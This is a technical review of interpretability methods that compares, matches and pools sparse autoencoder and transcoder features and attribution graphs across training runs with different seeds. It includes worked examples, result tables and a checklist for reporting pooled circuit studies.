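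Several sets of coordinates or tiles can represent the same shape equally well, so Bhalla and colleagues argue that different runs can produce different but equally valid features. For example, suppose the shape is a circle, each run places n features at equal distances around it, and run B's features fall halfway between run A's. The cosine between a feature and its nearest counterpart in the other run is then cos(180°/n).

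| Features per run | Cosine with the nearest counterpart |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.71 |
| 7 | 0.90 |

At a threshold of 0.7, no feature has a match when each run has three features, but every feature has one when each run has seven. The matches with seven are misleading because, if each feature responds only to its own stretch of the circle, it shares just half of that stretch with its partner. Tiling can produce both unmatched features and false matches.

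Bhalla and colleagues offer this as an explanation of instability but don't test it by comparing seeds. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) comes closer to testing it. A block-sparse featurizer resembles an SAE, but each unit is a small subspace, or block, instead of a single direction. The choice of axes within a block doesn't matter, so instability caused by that choice should disappear.

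The researchers trained ten runs on artificial activations with 128 concepts, half of them straight lines and half curved shapes. When they matched blocks between two runs by when the blocks were active, most had one clear counterpart. But some curved concepts occupied one block in some runs and two in others, so using larger units did not remove all the ambiguity. The researchers did not include an ordinary SAE as a baseline when comparing seeds. They also set the number of active blocks to the true number of concepts per input, which nobody knows for a real model.

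Decoder cosine is a poor way to find the features that share a curved concept. Bhalla and colleagues took the top three features each for colours, days and temperatures and tried to recover the three groups. Decoder cosine and ordinary correlation both failed. Two other methods worked well: counting how often one feature is active when another is, and fitting a statistical model that estimates which features tend to activate together or exclude each other after accounting for the other features. The test covers only nine features, but we should expect decoder cosine to fail because features for opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions.

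### Diagnosing one unmatched feature

The following procedure applies to a feature of run A that has no match in run B. The feature's decoder direction is d, and its coefficient on each token is z. The procedure combines tests from several studies, none of which applied the whole sequence to runs with different seeds.

1. **Check that there is something to explain.** Use text from outside the training data on which the feature is active at least 100 times, the minimum that Lim and colleagues set for their statistics. Rule out splitting, absorption and a partner that just misses the selection cutoff.

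2. **Check for undertraining.** Compare d with the same feature's direction at an earlier checkpoint. If it is still moving, train both runs for longer and match them again. If it has settled but removing it barely changes run A's reconstruction of the new text, treat it as noise.

3. **Measure how much of the feature run B is missing.** Let r be the part of each activation that run B fails to reconstruct, and compute

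   missing share = Σ z(r·d) / Σ z².

Adding the feature to run B changes its total squared error by Σz² × (1 − 2 × missing share), so the error falls if the share is above 0.5. Leask and colleagues used this stitching test for dictionaries of different sizes. If the feature's activation z is 2 and run B's residual r has a component of 1.6 along the feature's direction d, the missing share is 0.8 and the squared error falls by 2.4. A high share suggests that run B missed a concept, particularly if a third run has a match for the feature. Run B reconstructs nothing perfectly, so the share can be compared with the shares of well-matched features as a baseline.

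4. **If the missing share is low, look for a duplicate in run A.** Find the most similar feature in run B and then that feature's own one-to-one partner in run A. If this partner resembles the unmatched feature in direction and is active on many of the same tokens, spare capacity is the likely cause.

5. **If there is no duplicate, look for a group in run B.** Collect the features of run B that are most often active on the unmatched feature's tokens, and choose up to eight that give the lowest coverage error, the measure introduced for dictionaries of different sizes. The group should reach 0.25 or less on new text and do clearly better than a group of the same size built for an arbitrary direction.

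6. **Repeat the search in the other direction.** If each member of the group also needs several features of run A to represent it, the runs are probably using different axes or tiles for the same subspace. The two groups can then be compared as wholes, even though their individual features can't. If no group passes, record the feature as unexplained.

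## Pooling attributions and circuits across matched runs

Averaging two runs' circuits node by node can give a result that is true of neither run, even when the features are matched correctly. The runs may represent the same computation with different numbers of features, or with different features in the middle of the circuit.

### Two averages that fit neither run

Suppose a prompt mentions both Monday and Saturday. Run A has one feature for days of the week, with a total attribution of 0.6 over the two words. Run B has a separate feature for each day, each with an attribution of 0.3. One-to-one matching might pair run A's feature with run B's Monday feature, which gives an average of 0.45 and leaves the Saturday feature unmatched. Averaging the unmatched feature's attribution with zero restores the total to 0.6, but it makes Saturday look a third as important as Monday, which is wrong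 in both runs. Adding run B's two attributions before averaging gives 0.6 in both runs.

Adding attributions within a run works because the estimate is linear. With ∇m again the gradient of the metric, Δz a change in a coefficient and d a decoder direction, the attributions of two features add up to

∇m·(Δz₁d₁ + Δz₂d₂).

Run B's pair therefore gets the same total as run A's feature for any metric if both change the activation by the same vector. The coverage error used to build groups measures only the part of that vector along run A's direction, so comparing the totals on the prompts themselves is still necessary. The sum is also a first-order estimate, which can differ from the effect of removing both features from the model at once.

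In the second example, increasing an upstream feature by one unit raises the metric by 0.8 in both runs. The effect passes through a middle-layer feature X in run A's graph, but in run B's graph it passes through a feature Z, which has no match in run A.

| Link | Run A | Run B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| upstream feature → X | 1 | absent | 0.5 |
| X → metric | 0.8 | absent | 0.4 |
| upstream feature → Z | absent | 1 | 0.5 |
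| Z → metric | absent | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The averaged graph has two parallel paths, which suggests that removing X would halve the effect. But in run A removing X eliminates the effect, and run B has no X. The averaged graph also understates the total effect. A path's strength is the product of its links' strengths, so each averaged path has a strength of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and the two together have a strength of 0.4 instead of 0.8. Averaging the strengths of whole paths instead of single links restores the total but still leaves two paths in the graph.

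Both runs describe the same activations, so the model's computation is the same in both. If the middle-layer features X and Z represent the same content with different axes, they belong in one group. Otherwise, it is safer to pool the path's end-to-end effect, which doesn't require matching them.

The end-to-end effect is also easier to predict accurately. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li predicted how changing one feature in Pythia-70M would change the SAE coefficients two layers later. Passing the prediction through the middle layer's features gave a median error of 0.88, where predicting no change scores 1. Multiplying the derivatives of the two blocks and applying an encoder only at the last layer gave an error of 0.053. Even using the exact new coefficients of the middle layer's features gave an error of 0.996, because they omit the change in the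 part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

Attribution graphs usually use error nodes to represent the part of a model's activations that the features don't reconstruct. *circuit-tracer*, a package for building these graphs, computes the direct effect of every nonzero feature, error node and input token on the other features and on the output. Shi and colleagues describe graphs with one error node per token position and layer. These nodes are easy to line up across runs, but their contents differ, since one run's error node may contain what another run represents with a feature. A pooled graph should keep the error nodes, because a path that seems to be missing from one run may go through one of them.

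### Translating one graph into another run's features

Groups still require someone to decide which features belong together. Li shows that it is possible to skip this step and translate a whole graph at once. Suppose every decoder direction in run A is a weighted sum of run B's decoder directions, and every encoder row in run A is a weighted sum of run B's encoder rows. In matrix form,

D_A = D_B M and E_A = N E_B.

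Column i of M is a recipe for run A's upstream feature i in terms of run B's features, and row j of N does the same for run A's downstream feature j. Li calls M and N sparse maps because each recipe uses only a few of run B's features. Run A's graph is E_A J D_A, and J is the same for both runs. Replacing E_A and D_A with their recipes leaves run B's graph in the middle, with one map on each side:

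W_A = N W_B M.

The two dictionaries can have different widths. A one-to-one matching is the special case in which each recipe has a single ingredient.

For a two-feature example, let run B have upstream features for "blue" and "square", with perpendicular directions. Run A has "blue square", which is 0.8 of blue plus 0.6 of square, and "square". Downstream, run B has one feature that predicts a colour word and another that predicts a shape word. Run A has the colour-word feature and a broader "description" feature, whose encoder row is the sum of run B's two rows. With semicolons between the rows of each matrix,

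M = [0.8 0; 0.6 1], N = [1 0; 1 1].

Let one unit of blue raise run B's colour-word score by 2, and one unit of square raise its shape-word score by 1, with no other links. Then

W_B = [2 0; 0 1] and W_A = N W_B M = [1.6 0; 2.2 1].

One unit of "blue square" contains 0.8 of blue, which raises the colour-word score by 1.6, and 0.6 of square, which raises the shape-word score by 0.6. The description feature adds the two scores, so it rises by 2.2.

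Suppose run B's two encoder rows are perpendicular and have length one. One-to-one matching then pairs "blue square" with "blue" at a cosine of 0.80 and "description" with "shape word" at 0.71. The features within each of the other two pairs are identical, so all four pairs pass the 0.7 threshold. Even with the right scaling for each pair, the translated graph is [1.6 0; 0 1], which omits the strongest link in run A.

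Li scores a translation by the share of the original graph that it reproduces:

score = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared entries in the original graph).

The matching in this example scores 1 − 4.84/8.40 = 0.42, and the sparse maps score 1.

With real dictionaries the recipes are only approximate. If ΔD = D_A − D_B M and ΔE = E_A − N E_B are the parts they miss, the error in the translated graph is exactly

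W_A − N W_B M = ΔE J D_A + N E_B J ΔD.

Both terms contain J, so a small misfit in a direction that the block amplifies can cause a large error in the graph.

### How much of a graph transfers

Li tested sparse maps on TopK SAEs trained at layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, with a width of 16,384 and k = 32. Six runs differed in both initialization and data order, and Li translated each run's graph into each of the other five, for 30 comparisons. Two more runs shared an initialization and differed only in data order. The scores come from 1,024 token positions not used in training.

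The fitting procedure builds each recipe greedily. It adds the run B feature that best matches the part of the target still missing from the recipe, refits all the weights while keeping them nonnegative, and repeats. It stops when the recipe matches the target as closely as a single feature with a cosine of 0.9 would, or when the recipe has 32 features.

| Part of run A's graph | Translation | Different seeds | Same initialization, different data order |
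|---|---|---|---|
| Whole graph | one-to-one matching | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Whole graph | sparse maps | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Links between selected features | sparse maps, all of run B's features | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Links between selected features | sparse maps, only run B's selected features | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Links between selected features | one-to-one matching, only run B's selected features | 0.36 | 0.43 |

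On the whole graph, sparse maps reproduce more than twice as much as matching does. The gain grows steadily with the number of features per recipe. On a separate set of positions, the score was 0.25 with one feature, 0.34 with two, 0.40 with four, 0.46 with eight, 0.52 with sixteen and 0.57 with thirty-two. The score never levelled off, so these results don't suggest a natural group size.

Long recipes can fit almost anything to some extent, so the 0.57 needs to be compared with controls. Recipes of the same lengths with randomly chosen features scored less than 0.003. When Li kept the fitted recipes but shuffled run B's features, the scores fell below −0.5, worse than an empty graph. In a harder control, Li rotated run B's dictionary at random and fitted new recipes to it. These scored 0.13, so the method's flexibility accounts for some of the 0.57, but not most of it.

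Decoder directions were much easier to reproduce than encoder rows. A single feature was enough for 20% of decoder directions, and another 51% needed between two and 32. The remaining 29% could not be reproduced closely enough. 76% of encoder rows also could not be, although the maps still used the best fit available.

The individual recipes are also less reliable than the overall score. Li proves that two recipes that each leave a relative error τ can differ by at most 2τ/σ, where σ measures how independent the ingredients are and cannot exceed 1 for directions of length one. At Li's tolerance of τ = 0.436, this limit is at least 0.87, nearly as large as the vector being fitted, so two recipes for the same feature could be quite different. A recipe such as "blue plus square" is a candidate group that still has to pass the tests for groups.

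### What the selection cutoff removes

The fall from 0.85 to 0.47 in the table matters for ordinary attribution graphs because these graphs include only features with nonzero coefficients. With this restriction on both runs, sparse maps outperform one-to-one matching by 0.11, compared with 0.35 on the whole graph.

In the example, suppose run A selects "blue square" and "description", and run B selects "blue" and both of its downstream features. Run B's "square" feature scores 2.99, just below the cutoff of 3.00, so TopK sets its coefficient to zero. Run B's graph then has no column for "square", and the translated link from "blue square" to "description" falls from 2.2 to 1.6. If the score had been 0.02 higher, the link would have stayed at 2.2. The drop comes entirely from leaving "square" out of the graph. The underlying rate W depends on the weights and the Jacobian, so it didn't change.

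A feature can therefore narrowly miss inclusion in one run's graph even though its weights match well. Li looked at selected features whose best decoder match in the other run had a cosine of at least 0.9. That match was also selected at the same position in 84% of cases, compared with 8% when Li shuffled the positions. In the other 16% of cases, the second run's graph lacked a node for a feature that the run had learned.

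To locate the lost part of the graph, Li added unselected features back into run B's graph, starting with those closest to the cutoff. The nearest tenth recovered 73% of the drop, while a random tenth recovered 11%, so the loss is concentrated near the cutoff. This explains why the graphs differ, but adding that many features would make a graph unreadable. A tenth of the dictionary is about 1,635 features at each layer, compared with 32 selected ones, and including them all would increase the number of possible links at each position from 1,024 to about 2.8 million.

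This problem should be smaller in ReLU SAEs, because a feature's coefficient shrinks to zero before the feature drops out, whereas in a TopK SAE it jumps to zero from the cutoff. When Li removed one upstream feature, features that entered or left the next layer's selection accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in coefficients on five public pairs of TopK SAEs, and for 5% on one ReLU pair. The ReLU pair was also trained differently, so the size of the gap isn't due to the selection rule alone. The advantage applies to contributions, which include the coefficient, but a table of rates loses a feature's whole row or column under either rule.

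When pooling TopK graphs, it helps to look up the score of each selected feature's match in every other run, even where that match is not selected. Suppose a feature has attributions of 0.6 and 0.5 in two runs, and its match in a third run falls just below the cutoff. The average is 0.37 over all three runs, counting the third as zero, and 0.55 over the two where the feature is selected. Reporting 0.55 with the number of runs (two out of three), and marking the third run as a near miss, distinguishes this case from one where the third run has no such feature.

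However, recovering near misses doesn't necessarily explain the model's behavior better. Li built a "margin graph", which predicts every score after an intervention and then applies the TopK rule again. When Li removed one feature from a public Pythia-70M SAE, the margin graph reduced the median error in the next layer's predicted coefficients from 0.739 to 0.121. Li then wrote the predicted coefficients back into the model and measured its preference for the verb form that agrees with the subject. The margin graph's average error on this preference was 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the ordinary graph and 0.237 for predicting no change.

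The features that swap places at the cutoff cause this failure. Together, they change the reconstruction by a median of 1.25 to 1.72 times as much as the model's activation changes. In the real model, an opposite change in the reconstruction error cancels the excess, but Li's procedure kept that error fixed. The test covers only one task and one pair of SAEs, but it gives a reason to use near misses to explain why graphs disagree, and to require separate evidence that they affect the output.

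### Why combined features did little in the ablation tests

Combining features helped a great deal in this experiment but barely helped in Li's ablation tests on vision encoders. A weighted sum of all the features in the other run raised the number of passing pairs by 41, 47 and 62 out of 2,560 in the three settings. Building a replacement one feature at a time added at most five passing pairs.

The two experiments probably differ mainly in that sparse maps combine weights, while the ablation tests combine contributions. A combination of features' weights can match a direction exactly even if those features are active on the wrong inputs. In the ablation tests, the replacement has to be active on the same tokens as the original and with the right strength.

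For example, suppose the coloured shapes are equal numbers of blue squares, blue circles and red squares, with perpendicular directions of length one for "blue" and "square". Run A has a feature that is active only on blue squares, where it contributes blue + square. Run B has separate features for "blue" and "square", so the sum of their directions points exactly along run A's feature. But run B's features are also active on blue circles and red squares. Replacing run A's feature with both of them therefore gives an error of 1 at the edited layer, no better than removing nothing. Giving each the best weight, one half, reduces the error only to 0.5, which is above the limit of 0.25 for a pair to pass.

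In this example, searching for a replacement one feature at a time fails at the first step. Adding "blue" alone removes half the error on blue squares but creates an equal error on blue circles, so the search stops with no features. The search usually ended the same way in the ablation tests, adding nothing for 1,953 of the 2,048 weak matches at DINOv2 layer 6, 1,088 of 1,222 at SigLIP layer 11, and 466 of 544 at DINOv2 layer 11 with half the width.

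The measures also differ in that the graph score is an average weighted toward strong links, while each ablation pair either passes or fails. An error of 0.25 corresponds to a graph score of 0.75. With 0.75 as the cutoff, the 0.85 for selected features would pass, but the 0.57 for the whole graph and the 0.47 for graphs restricted to selected features would not.

The models and SAEs also differed, with the ablation tests using much denser ReLU SAEs. No one seems to have run both tests on the same SAEs, so we can't tell how much each difference contributes. The poor fit of the encoder rows suggests that the first explanation would also hold on language models, because the encoder rows largely determine when features are active.

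### Grouping features into supernodes

Researchers already group features to simplify a single attribution graph. *ADAG* (2026) describes a supernode as a set of features that seem to play a similar role over a particular set of examples. Researchers usually have to assemble these sets by hand, which Cao and colleagues point out is impractical at scale because a circuit can contain hundreds of features. They also note that pruning the graph too heavily can remove important intermediate steps.

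Several automatic methods group features by different kinds of similarity. Cao and colleagues measure the transport distance between the contexts in which features are active, and choose groups whose members are close together. To compare features from different layers, they represent each token by its concatenated activation vectors from all layers. This method groups features that respond to similar text, regardless of their effects.

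*ADAG* compares two features both by what drives them and by how they affect the output. It sets any negative similarity to zero, then takes the harmonic mean of the two similarities. If two features have a similarity of 0.9 on the input side and −0.8 on the output side, their ordinary average is 0.05, but *ADAG* sets the −0.8 to zero, which makes the harmonic mean zero. This keeps features with opposite effects separate, as pooling requires.

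*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) gives feature descriptions to a language model and asks it to form the groups. The model first groups the 50 most influential features and then assigns the rest in batches of 50. The instructions keep features that represent a concept separate from those that promote the corresponding word and those that suppress it. Weak or isolated features stay ungrouped. On prompts that require an intermediate step, such as finding Texas to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the pipeline recovered a supernode for that step in 97 of 100 cases.

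Grouping features by their descriptions is risky when comparing runs. A language model may label a group "Texas" in each run because the features in both groups respond to similar words, even if one group drives the answer and the other has no effect on it. The short, simple labels that these instructions require make such coincidences more likely. A shared name is a reason to compare the two groups' attributions, but it can't replace that comparison.

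It is better to form the groups from both runs together. At a given layer, the contexts that Cao and colleagues use are the same for every run. *ADAG*'s profiles also have the same coordinates in every run if they record how input tokens affect each feature and how the feature affects output words. A researcher can therefore cluster the features of both runs together and look for groups with members from each. A group with members from only one run may reflect a run-specific finding.

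No standard exists for judging pooled results. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups features by how they behave across related prompts, and notes that clustering SAE features has no accepted baseline. It compares its groups with matched random groups instead, which is a sensible minimum for pooling too. The paper tests one model on two-step factual questions and doesn't measure how sensitive the groups are to its thresholds.

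Once the groups are fixed, the way to add up their links depends on the direction. For effects on the output or on later features, the members' contributions can simply be added. For links into a group, suppose the group stands for a feature with coefficient z in the other run, and z ≈ Σ cⱼz′ⱼ, where cⱼ is the decoder cosine of member j. The rate at which an upstream feature i changes the group is then

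Σ cⱼW′ⱼᵢ,

with the sum over the selected members. Adding the incoming rates without these weights would count a broad group too heavily just because it has many members.

### Choosing what to pool

The right quantity to pool depends on which part of the circuit the claim is about.

| What to pool | When it suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Matched features only | The claim names particular features, and these pass the tests on text and on the metric. | It leaves out effects carried by unmatched features. |
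| Groups or supernodes | One run splits what another represents with a single feature, or the claim is about a concept. | A group can be broad enough to match almost anything. |
| Sparse maps | The aim is to compare whole tables of rates between two runs. | The recipes ignore when features are active. |
| Effects on the output | The claim is about behaviour, or the runs use different intermediate features. | The result doesn't show which route the effect takes. |

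Pooling only the matched features gives the most easily interpreted result and is a good start. How much it leaves out varies by prompt, so it helps to compute the share of total absolute attribution that the matched features carry in each run. The pooled graph is a fair summary if that share is 80% in every run, but at 20% the average may be accurate for each feature and still miss most of the circuit. Pooling groups of features can then recover some of the rest.

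Sparse maps are better for comparing graphs than for averaging them. Run A's table of rates is exact for run A's features because it comes directly from the model's Jacobian. A translation of run B's table approximates the same numbers and, with perfect maps, would reproduce them exactly. Averaging the two would therefore add fitting error without adding information about the model. The score is the useful result, particularly with only run B's selected features, because it shows how much of run A's graph someone working with run B could have found.

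Pooling output effects avoids most of the matching problem because the metric means the same thing in every run. For example, a researcher can identify the features for plural nouns in each run, remove them together, and average the change in the model's preference for "are" over "is". The removed sets can differ in size across runs, and downstream features don't have to match. The removed sets still have to represent the same concept, so the researcher needs to match features at only one place in the circuit.

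Measured output effects can also differ from those in the attribution graph, because the graph usually holds attention patterns fixed, while a real intervention can change them. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* suggests that this mismatch explains some of its failed interventions. Small circuits can also account for little of the behaviour. Shi and colleagues note that the circuits Marks and colleagues interpret have a faithfulness of 0.21, which means that they preserve about a fifth of the model's performance on the metric when mean values replace everything outside the circuit. Pooling several such circuits gives a more stable description, but it still covers only about a fifth of that performance.

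A fifth option, for feedforward layers, is to use the model's own neurons. Their order is fixed, so they don't need to be matched or pooled across seeds. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their initialization and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder cosines were both above 0.7. In most configurations, more than half of the shared features closely matched individual neurons. Even a transcoder with a million features had only about 22,000 stable ones, close to the 20,480 neurons in the original layer after accounting for sign.

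If most of what recurs across transcoder runs is already present in the neurons, a graph of neurons gives much of the same stability with less work. However, it brings back the polysemanticity that led researchers to use learned features. The result also concerns transcoders for feedforward layers and doesn't carry over to SAEs on the residual stream, which has no neurons to use instead.

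## What a pooled circuit claim can say

A circuit with many features is unlikely to recur in full, even when most of its features do. Suppose it has ten features, each with a 75% chance of having a match in another run. If these chances are independent, the probability that all ten have a match is

0.75¹⁰ = 0.056,

so the complete circuit recurs in about 6% of runs. Its parts do better. On average, 7.5 of the ten features recur, as do 56% of the links (0.75², because a link needs the features at both ends) and 32% of the paths through four features. A researcher who reports that three quarters of the features recur has said little about whether the circuit does.

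### Counting the circuit's own features

The 75% is the mean reappearance rate in Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 runs, but the rates have two peaks, and few features are near the mean. In the extreme case, 75% of features recur in every run and 25% recur in none. Ten features picked at random then have the same 6% chance as before of all recurring, but now 6% of circuits recur in full in every run and the other 94% never do.

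Real features are less extreme, but a single one that rarely recurs can still make the whole circuit rare. If ten features each recur independently in 97% of runs, the circuit recurs in 74%. Replacing one of them with a feature that recurs in 2% of runs lowers this to 1.5%.

A circuit's features aren't a random sample of the dictionary either. In Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 runs, hardly any of the most important features recurred, so a circuit built from them would have far fewer matches than the average suggests. A circuit in a different model might have more, but finding out requires counting matches for its own features.

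The count should also show which features are missing from each run. Suppose each of the ten features has a match in four of five other runs. If all ten are missing from the same run, the complete circuit recurs in the other four. If two different features are missing from each run, it recurs in none.

A feature can have a match in another run without being part of that run's circuit. A researcher can check this by building the circuit separately in each run and comparing the results. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) compares circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of links found in both circuits divided by the number found in at least one. The paper reports the index's mean and variance over all pairs of circuits, along with how well each circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. The index can also be computed on features instead of links, but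 it is lower than the percentage of features shared. For example, two ten-feature circuits with seven features in common share 70% of their features, but their index is 7/13, or 0.54.

### Coverage by attribution

In this invented example, the prompt is "The patient takes warfarin, so she should avoid", and the metric is log P("aspirin") − log P("alcohol"). Run A's circuit has ten features, and the researcher looks for their matches in run B. A feature's attribution estimates how much removing it would lower the metric, so a positive attribution means that the feature favours "aspirin" over "alcohol".

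| Feature in run A | Active per million tokens | Attribution | Match in run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| medical text | 4,000 | 0.50 | yes |
| words for avoiding | 500 | 0.40 | yes |
| verbs of advice | 6,000 | 0.30 | yes |
| prescriptions | 150 | 0.30 | yes |
| drug names | 200 | 0.30 | yes |
| commas before a conclusion | 9,000 | 0.10 | yes |
| third-person pronouns | 15,000 | 0.10 | yes |
| blood thinners | 2 | 1.40 | no |
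| drug interactions | 3 | 0.80 | no |
| warnings about alcohol | 5 | −0.80 | no |

Seven of the ten features have a match, so coverage by number is 70%. Coverage by attribution is the matched features' share of the total absolute attribution:

(sum of |attribution| over matched features) / (sum of |attribution| over all features) = 2.0 / 5.0 = 40%.

Using signed instead of absolute values would overstate the matched features' share as 59% (2.0 out of 3.4), because the feature for alcohol warnings cancels part of the effect of the other two unmatched features. The total should also include the graph's error nodes. If these add 1.25 to the total absolute attribution in run A, coverage falls to 32%.

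Run B needs the same calculation because its circuit may also rely on unmatched features. If the matched features cover 40% of run A's circuit and 75% of run B's, the pooled result describes less than half of the circuit found in run A.

Coverage by number can also be lower than coverage by weight. In *CIRCUS*, Parekh (2026) pruned attribution graphs at several thresholds and recorded how often each link survived. With three settings, the 625 links that survived every time were only 2.5% of those that survived at least once, but they had 78% of the graph's total absolute weight. This is expected, because pruning removes weak links first. Changing the seed doesn't favor strong links in this way, so these figures don't predict how much of a circuit will recur across SAE runs.

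Parekh's way of counting carries over to SAE runs. Parekh calls links that survive every pruning "core", those that survive at least half "contingent", and the rest "noise". "Noise" would be the wrong label for SAE runs, since a feature that appears in only one run may still represent a real concept.

### The bias toward common concepts

If the researcher drops the three unmatched features in the example, medical text becomes the largest contributor, and its share of the total absolute attribution rises from 10% to 25%. The pooled circuit then suggests that the model responds mainly to a medical setting and the word "avoid". A reader would expect little change if the patient took an antibiotic instead of warfarin, which is probably wrong because the feature for blood thinners has by far the largest attribution in run A.

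The dropped features are also the rarest, active 2 to 5 times per million tokens, compared with a median of 4,000 for the matched features. Rare features also agreed less in real runs, such as Song and colleagues' runs on Pythia-160M.

Many rare concepts never get a feature. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes a test with 3,200 artificial concepts whose frequencies varied widely. The four types of SAE tested each had 3,200 features, enough for one per concept, and each explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the concepts, and the other three types recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. Requiring a match across runs removes more of the rare concepts.

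Song and colleagues warn that consistency scores may favour dominant patterns over rare but important ones, such as features for minority groups or languages with little training text. The scores could also undervalue a circuit for a rare but dangerous behaviour. It is safer to keep unmatched features in the results, with their attributions and a note that they come from one run, than to remove them before averaging. If the unmatched features are much rarer than the matched ones, the pooled claim covers only the common concepts in the circuit.

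### Three claims and their evidence

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a common error: measuring one thing and making a claim about another. For example, researchers might show that a concept can be read from a model's activations and conclude that the model computes with it. The same error is easy to make with pooled circuits because they can support three kinds of claim.

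| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| A named feature takes part. | The blood-thinner feature raises the preference for "aspirin". | The feature has a match in most runs, the matches are active on the prompt, and removing them changes the metric by similar amounts. |
| A group or subspace takes part. | Several features that together represent blood thinners raise it. | Each run has a group that passes the tests on new text, and removing the whole group has a similar effect in each run. |
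| The output depends on the information. | The preference depends on warfarin being a blood thinner. | Changing this information in the input or the activations changes the preference. |

In the example, the first claim holds at most for run A. The second depends on finding a group for blood thinners in run B. The researcher can test the third straight away because it doesn't require any features to match.

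A claim about a named feature needs the most evidence. Matching weights are not enough, as Li's output test showed, and neither is steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations and watching the output. The silent matches in Bal's artificial model were never active on their concepts, so removing them had no effect, but steering with them strongly changed the right output. Because steering shows only that a direction can affect the output, testing whether the feature did so on a given input requires removing it.

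A removal that doesn't change the network's behaviour is harder to interpret. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that a network may have several pathways that are each sufficient for the same behaviour, so when one is removed, another may compensate. Removing the suspected alternatives together can reveal this compensation.

Groups of features are useful for comparing runs that divide the same information differently. But when run B's graph kept only its selected features, it lost much of what Li's sparse maps could translate between seeds. Anyone making a claim about a group should therefore say whether the group includes features that were inactive on the prompt.

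For a subspace, the researcher can remove all the activity along the group's decoder directions. If the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length one that span the subspace, and h̄ is the average activation, the edited activation is

h − UUᵀ(h − h̄).

This edit depends only on the subspace, so it is the same in two runs that divide the subspace among different features. The overlap between two subspaces with r dimensions each can be measured as the sum of the squared entries of U_AᵀU_B, divided by r. It is 1 if the subspaces are identical and averages r/d if they are random, where d is the length of the activation vector. For 8 dimensions out of 768, the random average is about 0.01. The edit also removes whatever other features contribute along these directions, so its effect should be attributed to the subspace and not to the group alone. The subspace also has to be small, because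 removing the 450 or more dimensions that GPT-2's unstable features occupy would disrupt almost any behaviour.

To test the third claim, the researcher can replace warfarin with an antibiotic, or copy the activations at one layer from the antibiotic prompt into the original. Copying activations can also test a circuit. Parekh copied the activations of a circuit's nodes from a prompt with a different answer and measured how far the output moved toward that answer. The mean shift was 19.4 for nodes in the core circuit and 6.8 for the same number of random nodes. Copying every node that survived at least one pruning gave 34.2, so the core circuit's shift was 57% of the largest observed.

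A successful edit doesn't show that the features are the model's own units. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also tested SAEs with some of their weights fixed at or near random starting values. These SAEs scored 0.73 on a benchmark for editing specific facts, and fully trained SAEs scored 0.72. Largely arbitrary directions can therefore be good enough to change the output, so the third claim can hold when the first does not.

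### From agreement to truth

Even if every feature has a match and all the effects agree, the pooled circuit could still misdescribe the model. The best evidence that agreement is meaningful comes from models with random weights, which have learned nothing.

Feature descriptions are a poor guide here because they often score about as well for randomized models as for trained ones. In Heap and colleagues' tests on Pythia-6.9B, the scores dropped to nearly chance only when each occurrence of a token got a new random vector. Features from randomized models also tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, while those from trained models responded to a wider variety in later layers.

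Agreement between runs is a better check on features than description scores. In Gerasimov and colleagues' control with a randomly initialized GPT-2, few features recurred across runs, although feature descriptions could still score well.

A pooled circuit needs its own version of this control. The researcher can randomize the model's weights and repeat the whole procedure, from training the SAEs to averaging the attributions. The randomized model has learned nothing that would make "aspirin" more likely, so a convincing pooled circuit in it would be a false positive. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests milder controls, such as using a partly trained model or randomizing a single block, which tests whether the circuit depends on what that block learned.

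The main reason for caution is that many of the features transcoders share across seeds are close copies of neurons. The table gives the counts from *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* for TopK transcoders at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, with k = 64.

| Width | Shared features | Shared features that match a neuron | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 | 78% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 9,600 | 74% |
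| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 | 67% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 | 62% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 | 48% |

A feedforward layer applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so the neurons' directions form a privileged basis built into the architecture. Independent runs can agree because they all find this basis. SAEs trained on the layer's output may agree for the same reason. In one pair, 76% of the recurring features matched a neuron, although by a looser criterion.

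This kind of agreement still reflects something about the model. The neuron-like features accounted for nearly all of the similarity between the transcoder's derivatives and those of the real layer. The cosine similarity was about 0.3 with either all the features or the neuron-like ones alone, and 0.05 with the rest. But neurons are often polysemantic when only moderately active, so a feature that copies one doesn't necessarily represent a single concept. The researcher may have rediscovered a known part of the model instead of finding a new concept.

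The result also depends on the selection rule. At a width of about 262,000, two JumpReLU transcoders shared 67,000 features, but only about 13,000 of a transcoder's features matched neurons. Neuron matches can therefore explain at most a fifth of the shared features, and nobody has yet explained the rest.

Runs can also share a mistake. If the lion feature in every run has absorbed the "starts with L" feature, every graph for a prompt about a lion will leave out "starts with L", and averaging the graphs will only make that omission look more certain. Song and colleagues warn that highly consistent dictionaries can still give plausible but unfaithful explanations. Agreement across seeds tests whether a result depends on the random start, but testing whether it describes the model's computation requires interventions on the model.

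### What a pooled study should report

- How many runs there were, what varied between them, and how the researcher checked that they didn't share an initialization.
- The matching rule, its threshold, and how many matches the same rule finds by chance.
- The number of runs in which each of the circuit's features has a match, and the number that contain the complete circuit.
- Coverage by number and by absolute attribution for each run, with error nodes included in the total.
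- The unmatched features, with their attributions and frequencies, and how the average treats them.
- Which of the three claims the study makes, and the effect of the relevant intervention in each run as well as on average.
- Results for shuffled matches, for random groups of the same size, and for a model with randomized weights.
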